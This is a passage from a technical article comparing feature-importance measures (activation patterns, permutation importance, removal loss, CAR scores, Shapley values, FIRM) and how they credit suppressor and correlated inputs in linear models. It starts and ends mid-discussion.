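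Haufe and colleagues therefore advise looking at a pattern only together with its score. When there is a target, they suggest using an unbiased estimate of the score's accuracy to decide whether the pattern is worth interpreting. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on analysing brain recordings over time, also urges caution with patterns from classifiers that perform poorly.

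If labels are available, we can also look for the source of the score's error by subtracting each input's covariance with the target from its covariance with the score. The difference is the input's covariance with the error. For the weights (1, −0.5), the electrodes have covariances of 1.5 and 0.5 with the score, and 1 and 0 with the signal. The difference is 0.5 for both, because the error is half the heartbeat and both electrodes record the heartbeat equally. A classifier's score usually has an arbitrary scale, so we must rescale it to predict the target before subtracting.

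## How do other importance measures treat the same correlated inputs?

Q and the activation pattern both come from each input's covariance with the score. At least six other dataset-wide importance measures are in use. In Haufe and colleagues' two-class example, Q is zero for the suppressor, while these other measures range from zero to 45% of the score's variance.

To compare the measures, we divide each by the variance of the score and treat the score itself as the quantity to predict. If the score was trained by least squares, its errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, so multiplying any of the resulting shares by the squared correlation between score and target gives the corresponding fraction of the target's variance. In the two-class example, the weights are (1, 2), the inputs have variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, and the score has a variance of 2.67.

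### Shuffling an input

Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the cases, leaves the other inputs in place, and measures how much the squared error rises. Breiman introduced it for random forests. A shuffled value is an independent draw from the same distribution as the original, so the difference between the two has a variance of 2Var(xⱼ). The score changes by wⱼ times this difference, and the error therefore rises by

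2wⱼ²Var(xⱼ) = 2βⱼ².

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) derives this formula for normally distributed data. In the two-class example, the increases are 6.54 and 1.20, or 2.45 and 0.45 times the variance of the score. An increase can exceed the variance because shuffling replaces an input with a wrong value, which is worse than having no value.

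Permutation importance measures how much the predictions rely on each input having its correct value. It ranks inputs in the same order as their absolute standardised weights, so it has the same problem with suppressors. In the earlier example with two signal electrodes and one that records only the heartbeat, the standardised weights were 0.69, 0.69 and −0.95. The heartbeat electrode therefore has nearly twice the permutation importance of either signal electrode.

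Gregorutti and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how correlation affects permutation importance. The effect depends on what we hold constant. If the weights and standard deviations stay the same, the formula gives the same value at any correlation. Gregorutti and colleagues instead fix the inputs' correlations with the target and let the best weights adjust. Suppose two inputs each have a correlation of 0.7 with a standardised target and 0.9 with each other. Their standardised weights are then 0.7/1.9 = 0.37, and each has a permutation importance of 0.27. An input that is independent of the others and has a correlation of only 0.5 with the target gets 0.50. With ten such near-duplicates instead of two, each would get only 0.01.

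To avoid discarding such a group, they recommend removing the least important input, retraining the model and recomputing every importance before removing another. In this example, the procedure removes one of the correlated pair first. The weight of the other then rises to 0.7 and its importance to 0.98, well above that of the independent input.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports a simulation with ten inputs, two of them correlated. Linear models gave permutation importances in line with the true weights at every level of correlation, but those from random forests and neural networks could be very misleading. Shuffling creates combinations of values that rarely or never occur in the training data, and a flexible model may behave unpredictably there. Because the simulation judged importances against the true weights, it doesn't show whether a suppressor should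 count as important.

Even by that standard, estimated weights cause a problem. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) proves that an input with a true weight of zero can keep a non-zero permutation importance however large the test set is, if it is correlated with other inputs. We can see why by writing ŵ for the estimated weights. With unlimited test data, the increase in error for such an input is

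2ŵⱼ × the sum of (wₖ − ŵₖ)Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) over all other inputs k.

This is zero if input j is uncorrelated with the others, even if its estimated weight is not zero. But suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.95, true weights of (1, 0) and estimated weights of (0.9, 0.1). The second input's importance is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019. More training data would shrink this false importance by bringing the estimates closer to the true weights. It would not shrink the importance of the suppressor in the two-class example, because the suppressor's weight of 2 is already correct.

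### Removing an input

Instead of shuffling an input, we can drop it and refit the score using the others. The loss of explained variance is

wⱼ²/(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ,

where (Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. The reciprocal of this entry is the variance of the part of input j that a linear prediction from the other inputs misses. In the harbour with correlated inputs, this is 0.75 for berths, so dropping berths loses 4² × 0.75 = 12 of the score's variance of 156. The removal loss also equals βⱼ² divided by the variance inflation factor. When the inputs are uncorrelated, it is therefore half the permutation importance, and otherwise it is smaller still.

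In the two-class example, removing x₁ leaves all of the score's variance unexplained, because x₂ alone can't predict the score. Removing x₂ leaves 18% unexplained. These figures measure what each input adds once the other is known, so the suppressor x₂ gets a nonzero value.

A regression's squared t-statistics are proportional to the inputs' removal losses, so ranking inputs by statistical significance gives the same order as ranking them by removal loss.

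*Feature Importance* (2023) describes the removal loss as easy to estimate and interpret, but criticizes its "correlation distortion", meaning that the loss depends on an input's correlation with the other inputs as well as on how strongly the prediction depends on that input. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which two perfectly correlated inputs both have a removal loss of zero, even if they predict the outcome very well. Dropping both for this reason would lose all the information they share.

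### Using one input alone

The opposite approach is to ask how much of the score's variance we can explain with input j alone. If the average score follows a straight line in that input, this first-order share is

Qⱼ²/Var(s),

the square of the input's correlation with the score. Otherwise, the exact share uses the square of FIRM. In the two-class example, the first-order shares are 0.82 and 0.

With only two inputs, the first-order share of one and the removal share of the other always add up to 1, because what we lose by removing one input is exactly what the other can't explain alone. The removal share of the suppressor, x₂, is therefore 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

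Comparing the two measures also helps identify suppression. An input whose removal share exceeds its first-order share is involved in suppression, either as a suppressor or as an input that benefits from one. Both inputs in the two-class example meet this condition, since x₁ explains 82% of the score's variance alone and 100% once x₂ is known, while x₂ explains 0% alone and 18% once x₁ is known. In the harbour example, berths explain 52% alone but only 8% once length is known, because most of their information overlaps with length.

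### Dividing the variance among the inputs

The remaining three measures divide the score's variance into shares that always add up to 1. The simplest is Pratt's product, which Hoffman proposed in 1960 and Pratt defended in 1987. The variance of the score is w·Σw, a sum with one term for each input, and Pratt's measure is that term:

wⱼ(Σw)ⱼ = βⱼQⱼ.

It is also the covariance between the score and wⱼxⱼ, the part of the score that input j contributes. Dividing it by the variance of the score gives wⱼaⱼ, the weight times the activation pattern. In the two-class example, the shares are 1 and 0.

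An input's share is negative when its weight and its Q have opposite signs. If the dealer's weight for berths is −3 instead of 4, then Σw is (17, 2) and the products are 5 × 17 = 85 for length and −3 × 2 = −6 for berths. They add up to the score's variance, 79, so length gets 108% and berths get −8%. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* calls such negative values a severe defect and reports that most authors discourage the measure. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) object to negative importance in another measure because an input that the function doesn't use gets zero, and so ranks above a negative one that it does use. The same objection applies here.

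CAR scores avoid negative shares. They are the entries of

R^½β,

which are the weights that the inputs get after symmetric whitening. Multiplying them by R^½ again gives Q, so CAR scores are halfway between the standardised weights and the corrected vector. Their squares add up to the variance of the score. In the two-class example, the CAR scores are 1.59 and 0.36, and the shares are 0.95 and 0.05.

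The suppressor has a nonzero share because each whitened input is a mixture of the original ones. The whitened version of x₂ is 1.08 times the standardised x₂ plus 0.24 times the standardised x₁, so it contains some of the signal. CAR scores measure the importance of these whitened inputs, so they apply to the original inputs only to the extent that the two are similar.

The Shapley split adds the inputs to the prediction one at a time, records how much each raises the explained variance, and averages the gains over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In regression, statisticians call it LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described it in 1980.

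With two inputs, there are only two orders. The suppressor explains nothing if it comes first, but if it comes second, it raises the explained share from 82% to 100%. Its Shapley share is the average of 0 and 18%, or about 9%, leaving 91% for x₁. In general, if the inputs are jointly normal and we already know those in a set u, adding input j raises the explained variance by

Cov(xⱼ, s | x_u)²/Var(xⱼ | x_u),

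where the vertical bar means that the inputs in u are held fixed. If u is empty, this is Qⱼ², and if u contains all the other inputs, it is the removal loss. The Shapley split therefore averages over a range of questions, with the first-order measure at one end and the removal loss at the other.

Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies these four conditions: the shares add up to the total; inputs that add the same amount to every set get equal shares; an input that never adds anything gets zero; and if we add two games together, each input's shares add too. Owen and Prieur argue for the method because it meets these conditions and because its shares of explained variance are never negative. The drawback is that d inputs require evaluating 2ᵈ − 1 input sets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

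Genizi's alternative requires less computation and starts from the squared CAR scores. It divides each whitened input's share among the original inputs in proportion to their squared correlations with that whitened input. For two inputs, the result always equals the Shapley split, so it is again 0.91 and 0.09 in the two-class example.

Pratt's product is also a Shapley value, but it uses a different definition of the value of a set of inputs. Owen and Prieur note that if we value each set by the variance of the sum of its terms, the Shapley value of a term is its covariance with the total. In the two-class example, the term 2x₂ has a variance of 0.60 on its own, but adding it to x₁ changes the variance from 3.27 to 2.67, a difference of −0.60. These two contributions average to zero, which is Pratt's value for the suppressor. To know how a Shapley value treats a suppressor, we therefore need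 to know which quantity is being divided among the inputs.

### The six measures side by side

The table gives the shares for the two-class example, the harbour with correlated inputs (length, then berths), and the near-duplicate inputs, to which least squares gives weights of 0.90 and −0.10.

| Measure | Formula, before dividing by Var(s) | Two-class example | Harbour | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
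| Permutation | 2βⱼ² | 2.45, 0.45 | 1.28, 0.21 | 2.51, 0.03 |
| Removal | wⱼ²/(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ | 1.00, 0.18 | 0.48, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.002 |
| First-order | Qⱼ² | 0.82, 0 | 0.92, 0.52 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| Pratt | wⱼ(Σw)ⱼ | 1, 0 | 0.77, 0.23 | 1.12, −0.12 |
| Squared CAR | (R^½β)ⱼ² | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| Shapley (LMG) | average gain over all orders | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.56, 0.44 |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, every measure except permutation gives βⱼ²/Var(s), and permutation gives twice that. With correlated inputs, only the measures in the last three rows are guaranteed to add up to 1 across the inputs, and only Pratt's product can be negative.

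The measures disagree most on the near-duplicates. Either input explains nearly everything that the pair explains, so both have high first-order shares and low removal shares. Shapley splits the credit almost evenly, whereas Pratt's product splits it roughly in proportion to the weights and is therefore sensitive to the training method. In the earlier comparison of lasso weights of (1, 0) with ridge weights of (0.5, 0.5) at a correlation of 0.95, the two scores make nearly the same predictions. For the lasso, Pratt's shares are 1 and 0, while the Shapley shares are 0.55 and 0.45. For ridge, both measures give equal shares.

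Four of the six measures give the suppressor a non-zero share, and three of those (removal, squared CAR and Shapley) use the correlations between the inputs. So a measure can use the covariance matrix and still give a suppressor a non-zero share. The first-order share and Pratt's product give x₂ zero because each contains the factor (Σw)ⱼ, the input's covariance with the score, which is zero for x₂. The removal loss instead uses the covariance matrix to find how much of x₂ the other input can't replace. Shapley averages this loss with the zero from the first-order measure.

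The zero also depends on the score. With the weights of (1, 0.1) from the heavy ridge penalty, the suppressor's first-order share in the two-class example is 17% and its Shapley share is 8%. Its removal share is less than 0.1%, because its weight in the score is so small. For the best score the order is reversed, with the removal share the largest of the three and the first-order share the smallest.

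With three or more inputs, the Shapley share can lie outside the range between the first-order and removal shares. In the heartbeat example, with signal and heartbeat independent and equally variable, the Shapley shares are 0.75 for the first electrode and 0.25 for the second. Now add a third electrode that, like the second, records only the heartbeat. Each heartbeat electrode has a first-order share of zero because it explains nothing alone, and a removal share of zero because the other can replace it. But in one order out of six, it comes after the first electrode and before its copy. It then raises the explained share from 50% to 100%, so its Shapley share is 0.5/6, or about 8%. An analyst who looked only at the first-order and removal shares would see zero for both heartbeat electrodes, although removing both would leave half of the score's variance unexplained.

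The measures also differ for an input with a weight of zero. Permutation importance, removal loss and Pratt's product are always zero for such an input, but the other three may not be. Owen and Prieur find that if the score is just x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of ρ with x₁, the Shapley share of x₂ is ρ²/2. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this result undesirable.

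### Choosing inputs for a prediction

One practical test of an importance measure is whether it helps find the inputs with non-zero weights when data are limited. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* reports simulations of this test. In each simulation, the researchers ranked the inputs, used separate validation data to decide how many to keep, and repeated the process 200 times. One of the rankings they tested used partial correlation, which gives the same order as removal loss.

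The most revealing simulation had 40 inputs. Ten had non-zero weights, five of 3 and five of −2. These ten had correlations of 0.9 with one another and were uncorrelated with the other 30. The table gives average results for 50 cases. The error is the extra squared error from using imperfect weights, divided by the error that would remain with perfect weights.

| Method | Relevant inputs found (of 10) | Irrelevant inputs kept | Extra error |
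|---|---|---|---|
| CAR scores | 8.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Genizi's measure | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Elastic net | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| Lasso | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.61 |
| Partial correlation | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.89 |

The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. Partial correlation did badly because the ten inputs overlap so much. With the true weights, removing any one of them loses at most about 3% of the score's variance, which is hard to detect in 50 cases. The CAR method also had the advantage of using covariance estimates designed for small samples, whereas the partial-correlation method used ordinary least squares. But Genizi's measure also used ordinary least squares and did far better than partial correlation, so the choice of measure seems to matter here.

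This example also shows how negative shares can mislead. With the true weights, Pratt's product is about 0.50 for each input with a weight of 3 and −0.30 for each with a weight of −2. It is exactly zero for the 30 irrelevant inputs, so they all rank above the five relevant inputs with negative shares.

CAR scores didn't always outperform the other methods. In an easier simulation with eight inputs, moderate correlations and little noise, CAR scores and partial correlation had the same extra error, 0.11. With stronger correlations and much more noise, the elastic net had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for CAR scores and 0.17 for partial correlation.

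### Common explanation methods and a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues calculated what many popular explanation methods give for a suppressor. Their 2023 example has the same structure as the two-class example. The class means are 1 and −1 for x₁ and zero for x₂, and the noise has standard deviations of s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best weights are

w = α(1, −cs₁/s₂),

where α scales the weight vector to length 1. The suppressor has a non-zero weight whenever c is not zero.

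| Method | What it does | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the score in each input | w₂ |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear score to the model's output near one case | Proportional to w₂ |
| Partial dependence | Averages the score after setting one input to a fixed value in every case | A line with slope w₂ |
| Pixel flipping | Sets the input's weight to zero and measures the rise in error | α²c²s₁² |
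| Permutation | Shuffles the input and measures the rise in error | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the average slope by the input's distance from a baseline | w₂ × distance |
| Counterfactual | Finds the smallest change to a case that reaches the decision boundary | A change proportional to w₂ |
| Marginal plot | Plots the conditional expected score | A flat line |
| FIRM | Takes the standard deviation of the marginal plot | 0 |
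| Activation pattern | Takes the input's covariance with the score | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | Multiplies the weight by the pattern | 0 |

The suppressor's Shapley values for single predictions are also generally non-zero, whether the calculation ignores the correlations between inputs or accounts for them in the way *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proposes.

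The table corrects the paper's formula for integrated gradients. The printed formula is half the weight times the difference between the squares of the input and its baseline. But a linear score has the same slope everywhere, so the correct result is the weight times the difference between the input and its baseline. With a weight of 1, a baseline of 0 and an input of 4, the printed formula gives 8, although the score changes by only 4. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the suppressor's attribution is non-zero whenever the suppressor differs from its baseline.

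The printed activation pattern has a different error. Its value for x₁ is αs₁²(1 − c²), which would be zero if x₁ contained no noise at all. This omits the variance of the class signal, which is 1. The covariance of x₁ with the score is

α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)).

The result for x₂ is zero either way, because x₂ contains none of the signal.

Wilming and colleagues also examine Shapley values based on R², the fraction of the target's variance that a set of inputs explains. In one version, they train a single score and value each set by summing each input's weight times its correlation with the target. Each input adds a fixed amount to this sum, so its Shapley value is that amount, which is Pratt's product again. The suppressor gets zero because it is uncorrelated with the target. They conclude that R² combined with Shapley values is suitable for this problem, but Pratt's product alone gives the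 same zero.

In the other version, they retrain the score for each set and find a negative value for the suppressor. This can't be right for R², which never falls when we add an input and refit. The negative value arises because they scale the weight vector to length 1, so x₁ gets a smaller weight when x₂ is present. With properly refitted scores,

R² = 1/(1 + s₁²) for x₁ alone, and R² = 1/(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)) for both inputs.

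The suppressor's Shapley value is half the difference, which is positive whenever the noise is correlated. It corresponds to the 9% in the two-class example.

The methods that give the suppressor zero importance are closely related. The marginal plot and FIRM use the suppressor's average relation to the score, the activation pattern uses its covariance with the score, and PatternAttribution and the single-score version of R² multiply a covariance or correlation by the weight. Since these are all forms of one idea, we should expect them to agree, and their agreement isn't independent evidence that the idea is right.

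Wilming and colleagues note that their example is limited because a real suppressor will rarely be completely unrelated to the target. If it contains a little of the signal, it isn't clear what its true importance should be.

### A benchmark with 64 pixels

Wilming and colleagues had earlier compared many of these methods on simulated 8-by-8-pixel images. The layout was much like the one in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, with the class signal in the two left corners, a distractor in the two upper corners and correlated noise everywhere.

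They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The signal made up between 0% and 8% of the mixture, and the distractor and noise made up the rest in equal parts. They trained linear classifiers without penalties on 800 images from each dataset and kept the other 200 for validation. On the validation images, the classifiers did no better than chance when there was no signal and were almost always right when the signal was 8%.

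The researchers counted a pixel as truly important if it contained the signal, and judged each method by two scores. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the second, they set a threshold that at least 90% of the pixels without signal fall below, then took the fraction of pixels above it that contain the signal. They chose this score because a good classifier need not use every signal pixel, so a method shouldn't score much lower for leaving some out.

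The activation pattern, FIRM, PatternAttribution and PatternNet all approached perfect scores at the highest signal strength. PatternNet is a related method that is meant to equal the activation pattern for a linear classifier. Each pixel's correlation came next, as in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, and its scores varied more between datasets.

LIME, permutation importance and a close variant of it levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance, even though the classifiers they explained were nearly perfect. Both permutation methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal. SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain single predictions, did moderately well.

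In a harder version, the researchers removed the signal from the lower left corner, leaving it in only eight pixels, all affected by the distractor. The pattern and FIRM still did best. The methods that had trouble with suppressors did significantly worse on the threshold-based score than they had with two signal patches.

Both studies by Wilming and colleagues define an important input as one that depends statistically on the target, a definition that is open to dispute. It largely determines which methods score well. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if its entry in the true signal pattern is non-zero, and the activation pattern estimates those entries. Its high score shows that 800 images are enough for a good estimate. Permutation importance measures reliance on an input instead, so its low score doesn't show that it measures reliance badly.

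If the benchmark had instead counted every pixel with a non-zero weight in the best score as important, practically all 64 pixels would have qualified, because the noise is correlated across the whole image. That would have left no unimportant pixels to test the methods on. The target-based definition allows a test, but it also makes the classifier unnecessary. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in their linear data, each pixel's covariance with the class is enough to produce an optimal map.

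## Should an input that the score never reads receive credit?

If an input has a weight of zero, changing it does not change the score. The corrected vector can still give that input a large importance, as it did for the near-duplicate that the lasso dropped. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ and a score equal to x₁, the weights are (1, 0), but Q is (1, ρ).

Zien and colleagues count giving credit to an unread input as a strength of FIRM, because it can reveal important features that the trained score uses only indirectly. Others regard such credit as a plain error about how the score works.

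### A motif that rarely appears intact

The main example in favour of such credit comes from DNA. Zien and colleagues generated random sequences and planted the motif GATTACA in half of them, around position 35 with a standard deviation of 7. Because biological motifs are seldom perfectly preserved, they also replaced one letter in each planted copy with a random letter. The new letter matched the old one about a quarter of the time, so roughly three in four copies contained an error. They then trained a support vector machine on 2,500 sequences with the motif and 2,500 without.

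The score is linear in a very large number of yes-or-no inputs, one for each short string at each position. If string y starts at position i, the score rises by the weight w_{y,i}. These weights were a poor guide to the motif because the weight of GATTACA was erratic and the weights of strings one or two letters away from it looked random. Under the corrected measure, GATTACA was the most important string at positions 20 to 50, and strings that differed from it by one letter also had significant importance.

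The weights failed because only about 25% of the planted copies of the motif are intact, whereas any given three-letter piece is intact in 1 − (3/7 × 3/4) = 68% of them. The machine therefore spreads its weight over many short pieces.

The measure behind this result is the one that FIRM generalises, the positional oligomer importance matrix, or POIM (an oligomer is a short string of DNA letters). It has an entry for every string z and position j:

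Q′(z, j) = E[s(X) | z starts at position j] − E[s(X)].

The averages are over a statistical model of random DNA. In general this is a Markov model, in which each letter depends on the few before it, but here every letter was independent and equally likely.

A simplified score shows how the motif can receive credit even though its own weight is zero. Suppose the five three-letter pieces of GATTACA (GAT, ATT, TTA, TAC and ACA) each have a weight of 1 at the matching position, and every other string has a weight of zero. A random sequence scores 5/64, or about 0.08, on average, and a sequence with the whole motif in place scores 5. The POIM entry for GATTACA is the difference, 4.92. The entry for GAT is only 1.27, because a random sequence with GAT in place usually lacks the other pieces. GATCACA, with one wrong letter, still contains GAT and ACA and gets 1.92.

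We multiply a POIM entry by √(p/(1 − p)) to get FIRM, where p is the probability that the string occurs at that position. (The preprint prints this fraction upside down.) Long strings are rare, so the factor shrinks quickly with length. In the simplified score, FIRM is 0.04 for GATTACA and 0.16 for GAT, which reverses their order. The published comparison still holds because it involved only seven-letter strings, which all have the same factor. But the POIM is better for finding a motif when comparing strings of different lengths.

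The DNA experiment is also weaker support for crediting unread inputs than it seems, because the score does read the letters that make up GATTACA. Writing the motif into a random sequence raises the simplified score by 4.92 on average, so even someone who cares only about the effects of changes should accept the credit. In the opening example, however, we can change x₂ without changing x₁, and the score stays the same.

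### Two ways to split a single prediction

Critics of such credit build on that last point. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a rule called Dummy, which Chen and colleagues describe as giving an input zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Q breaks this rule whenever an unread input is correlated with the score.

Researchers have argued over this rule mostly in work on Shapley values for single predictions. There, each input's credit is the average change in the expected score when we reveal its value, and the credits add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the inputs that we haven't yet revealed.

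Marginal Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known inputs. For a linear score, each unknown input k then contributes wₖμₖ on average, where μₖ is its mean. Revealing input j replaces wⱼμⱼ with wⱼxⱼ, whatever else we know, so every order gives the same change and

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).

Marginal Shapley values give zero credit, for every case, to an input that the score never reads. Across the dataset, the standard deviation of φⱼ is |βⱼ|, so marginal Shapley values are a case-by-case version of the standardised weights.

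Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs according to their correlations with the known ones. If the score is x₁ and the average of each input follows a straight line in the other, the expected score is 0 when we know nothing, ρx₂ when we know only x₂, and x₁ as soon as we know x₁. The two possible orders give these credits:

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ revealed first | x₁ | 0 |
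| x₂ revealed first | x₁ − ρx₂ | ρx₂ |
| Average of the two | x₁ − ρx₂/2 | ρx₂/2 |

The unread input now gets credit of ρx₂/2. The straight-line averages hold for normally distributed inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* that these averages also hold for other elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate t.

When an input is revealed first, its gain is the expected score given that input minus the overall average. FIRM is the standard deviation of this gain. For x₂ the gain is ρx₂, so FIRM is |ρ|. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ has half that standard deviation, because it averages this gain with the zero gain from revealing x₂ second.

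Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional formula for any linear score with two standardised inputs:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

and the same with the subscripts swapped for φ₂. In the harbour with correlated inputs, a 10-metre boat with five berths scores 14 above average. The marginal values are 10 for length and 4 for berths, and the conditional values are 8.5 and 5.5. A 10-metre boat with only three berths scores 6 above average, which the marginal values split into 10 and −4 and the conditional values into 13.5 and −7.5.

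Conditional credit can look odd because it can be nonzero even when the score is average. Suppose ρ = 0.8, x₁ is at its average of 0, and x₂ is 2. The score is then average too, and both marginal values are zero, but the conditional values are −0.8 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

### Explaining an algorithm or describing the data

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They defined its Shapley values with conditional averages but assumed independent inputs to make the calculation feasible, which replaces the conditional averages with marginal ones. Later researchers disagreed about whether the mistake was the conditional definition or the independence assumption.

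*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* defends the conditional definition and aims to estimate it accurately. When we know only some of the inputs, the conditional average predicts the score with the least expected squared error. The paper warns that assuming that inputs are independent when they are strongly correlated can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear score.

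*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues the opposite, that the marginal values were already right and attempts to improve on them are misguided. The paper distinguishes an object's real features from the numbers someone enters into the algorithm. A person's height and weight may influence each other or share a cause, but the entered numbers don't, so we can enter a different height and leave the weight as it was. The inputs are the only causes of the output, so to find the effect of setting some of them, we should let the rest keep their usual joint distribution. This gives the marginal average and requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world.

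Their argument is convincing if the question is what the algorithm does with its inputs, but their numerical tests add little to it. They applied both methods to linear functions, some with simulated normal inputs and some fitted to smartphone sensor data, and found larger errors for the conditional values. But they defined the correct credit as wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is the marginal value, so the tests measure only how much the two methods differ and can't show which one is right.

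Critics often object that marginal values, like permutation importance, rely on impossible cases. In Rozenfeld's example, a model takes age and possession of a driving licence as inputs, and filling in their values independently produces licensed drivers under 16. For a linear score, the marginal value depends only on the input's weight, value and mean, so these impossible combinations don't change it, though one may still doubt whether an explanation should refer to such people.

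Rozenfeld's more basic objection is that, with two inputs, conditional values are the average of the credits we would get if x₁ caused x₂ and if x₂ caused x₁, even when neither causes the other. He concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed. This is a good reason not to read conditional values as causal effects. The objection matters less if we read them as information, because learning x₂ changes our best guess of x₁ whatever the reason for the correlation.

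### Loans and leukaemia genes

For Chen and colleagues, the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They illustrate the two aims with two experiments. (They call marginal values interventional and conditional values observational.)

For the first aim, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their means in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This had to happen because the model's log-odds are linear, so setting an input to its mean removes exactly wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ). Still, the experiment shows that an applicant who follows the conditional ranking would change some inputs that barely affect the decision.

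The second experiment used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a lasso to predict it. They ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using marginal values and once using conditional values. At every point in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 true genes than the marginal one. Some of the true genes had a weight of zero because the lasso had kept correlated genes instead, and only conditional values can recover those genes.

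Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, also helped the marginal values identify more true genes. They then did about as well as the conditional values had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours. In this experiment, credit for unread genes mainly compensated for the lasso's arbitrary choices among correlated genes.

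The same researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) wasn't an input, so its marginal value was zero. When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, its conditional values were non-zero and the other features became relatively less important. Conditional values depend on which unread features we list. In the opening example, x₁ gets a credit of x₁ if we leave x₂ off the list and x₁ − ρx₂/2 if we include it. Q doesn't have this problem, because the entry for x₁ is 1 either way.

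### When credit matches a real intervention

Suppose we could change x₂ in the world and let any effect on x₁ occur before computing the score. Whether the score would change depends on why the two are correlated, which we can't learn from the covariance matrix.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) make an input's credit depend partly on whether it affects the other inputs. When they reveal an input, they treat its value as the result of an outside intervention, written do(X₂ = x₂) in Judea Pearl's notation. The other inputs then change only if X₂ affects them. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they apply the intervention to the real-world feature, so its effects on other features count toward its credit.

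If x₂ causes x₁ and nothing else connects them, setting x₂ to a given value changes the average score by ρx₂. If x₁ causes x₂, or a common cause drives both, setting x₂ changes neither x₁ nor the score. The table shows the credit given to the unread input x₂ in each case.

| Reason for the correlation | Real effect of setting x₂ | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | ρx₂ | 0 | ρx₂/2 | ρx₂/2 |
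| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 0 | ρx₂/2 | 0 |
| A common cause drives both | 0 | 0 | ρx₂/2 | 0 |

Only the causal values are zero exactly when the real effect is zero. In the first row, even they give x₂ only half of its effect, because they average over both orders and x₂ can't affect the score once x₁ is fixed. Frye and colleagues proposed an asymmetric version that uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives x₂ the full ρx₂ and x₁ the remaining x₁ − ρx₂.

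Q for x₂ is ρ in all three rows. In the first row, this equals the change in the average score when an intervention raises x₂ by one standard deviation. In the other two rows, the effect of that intervention is zero, so the weight is correct and Q overstates the effect. We can therefore read Q causally only if an input's association with the score comes entirely from the input's own causal effects.

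The chain in the first row explains the example above, where an average score got credits of −0.8 and 0.8. Let x₁ be temperature and x₂ be how summery the time of year is. Suppose the score predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. On a midsummer day with average temperature, the season raises the expected number of rentals, and the unusually cool weather cancels the gain.

Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern in a nonlinear model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days of about 13 degrees. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal values also included the effect of the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain events,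 by comparing them with what is normal, but they acknowledge that the claim still needs user studies.

Someone has to supply the causal information this approach needs. Heskes and colleagues reduce it to a partial order, such as season before weather, and a judgement on whether the features within each group influence one another or share a hidden cause. If that judgement is wrong, the credits will be wrong too.

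### Credit for a relation to the target

Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues call an input important only if it depends statistically on the target. An input that the score never reads can therefore still receive credit if it is related to the target, although the rule doesn't determine how much.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, extend this position to Shapley values and to causes. In their main example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is

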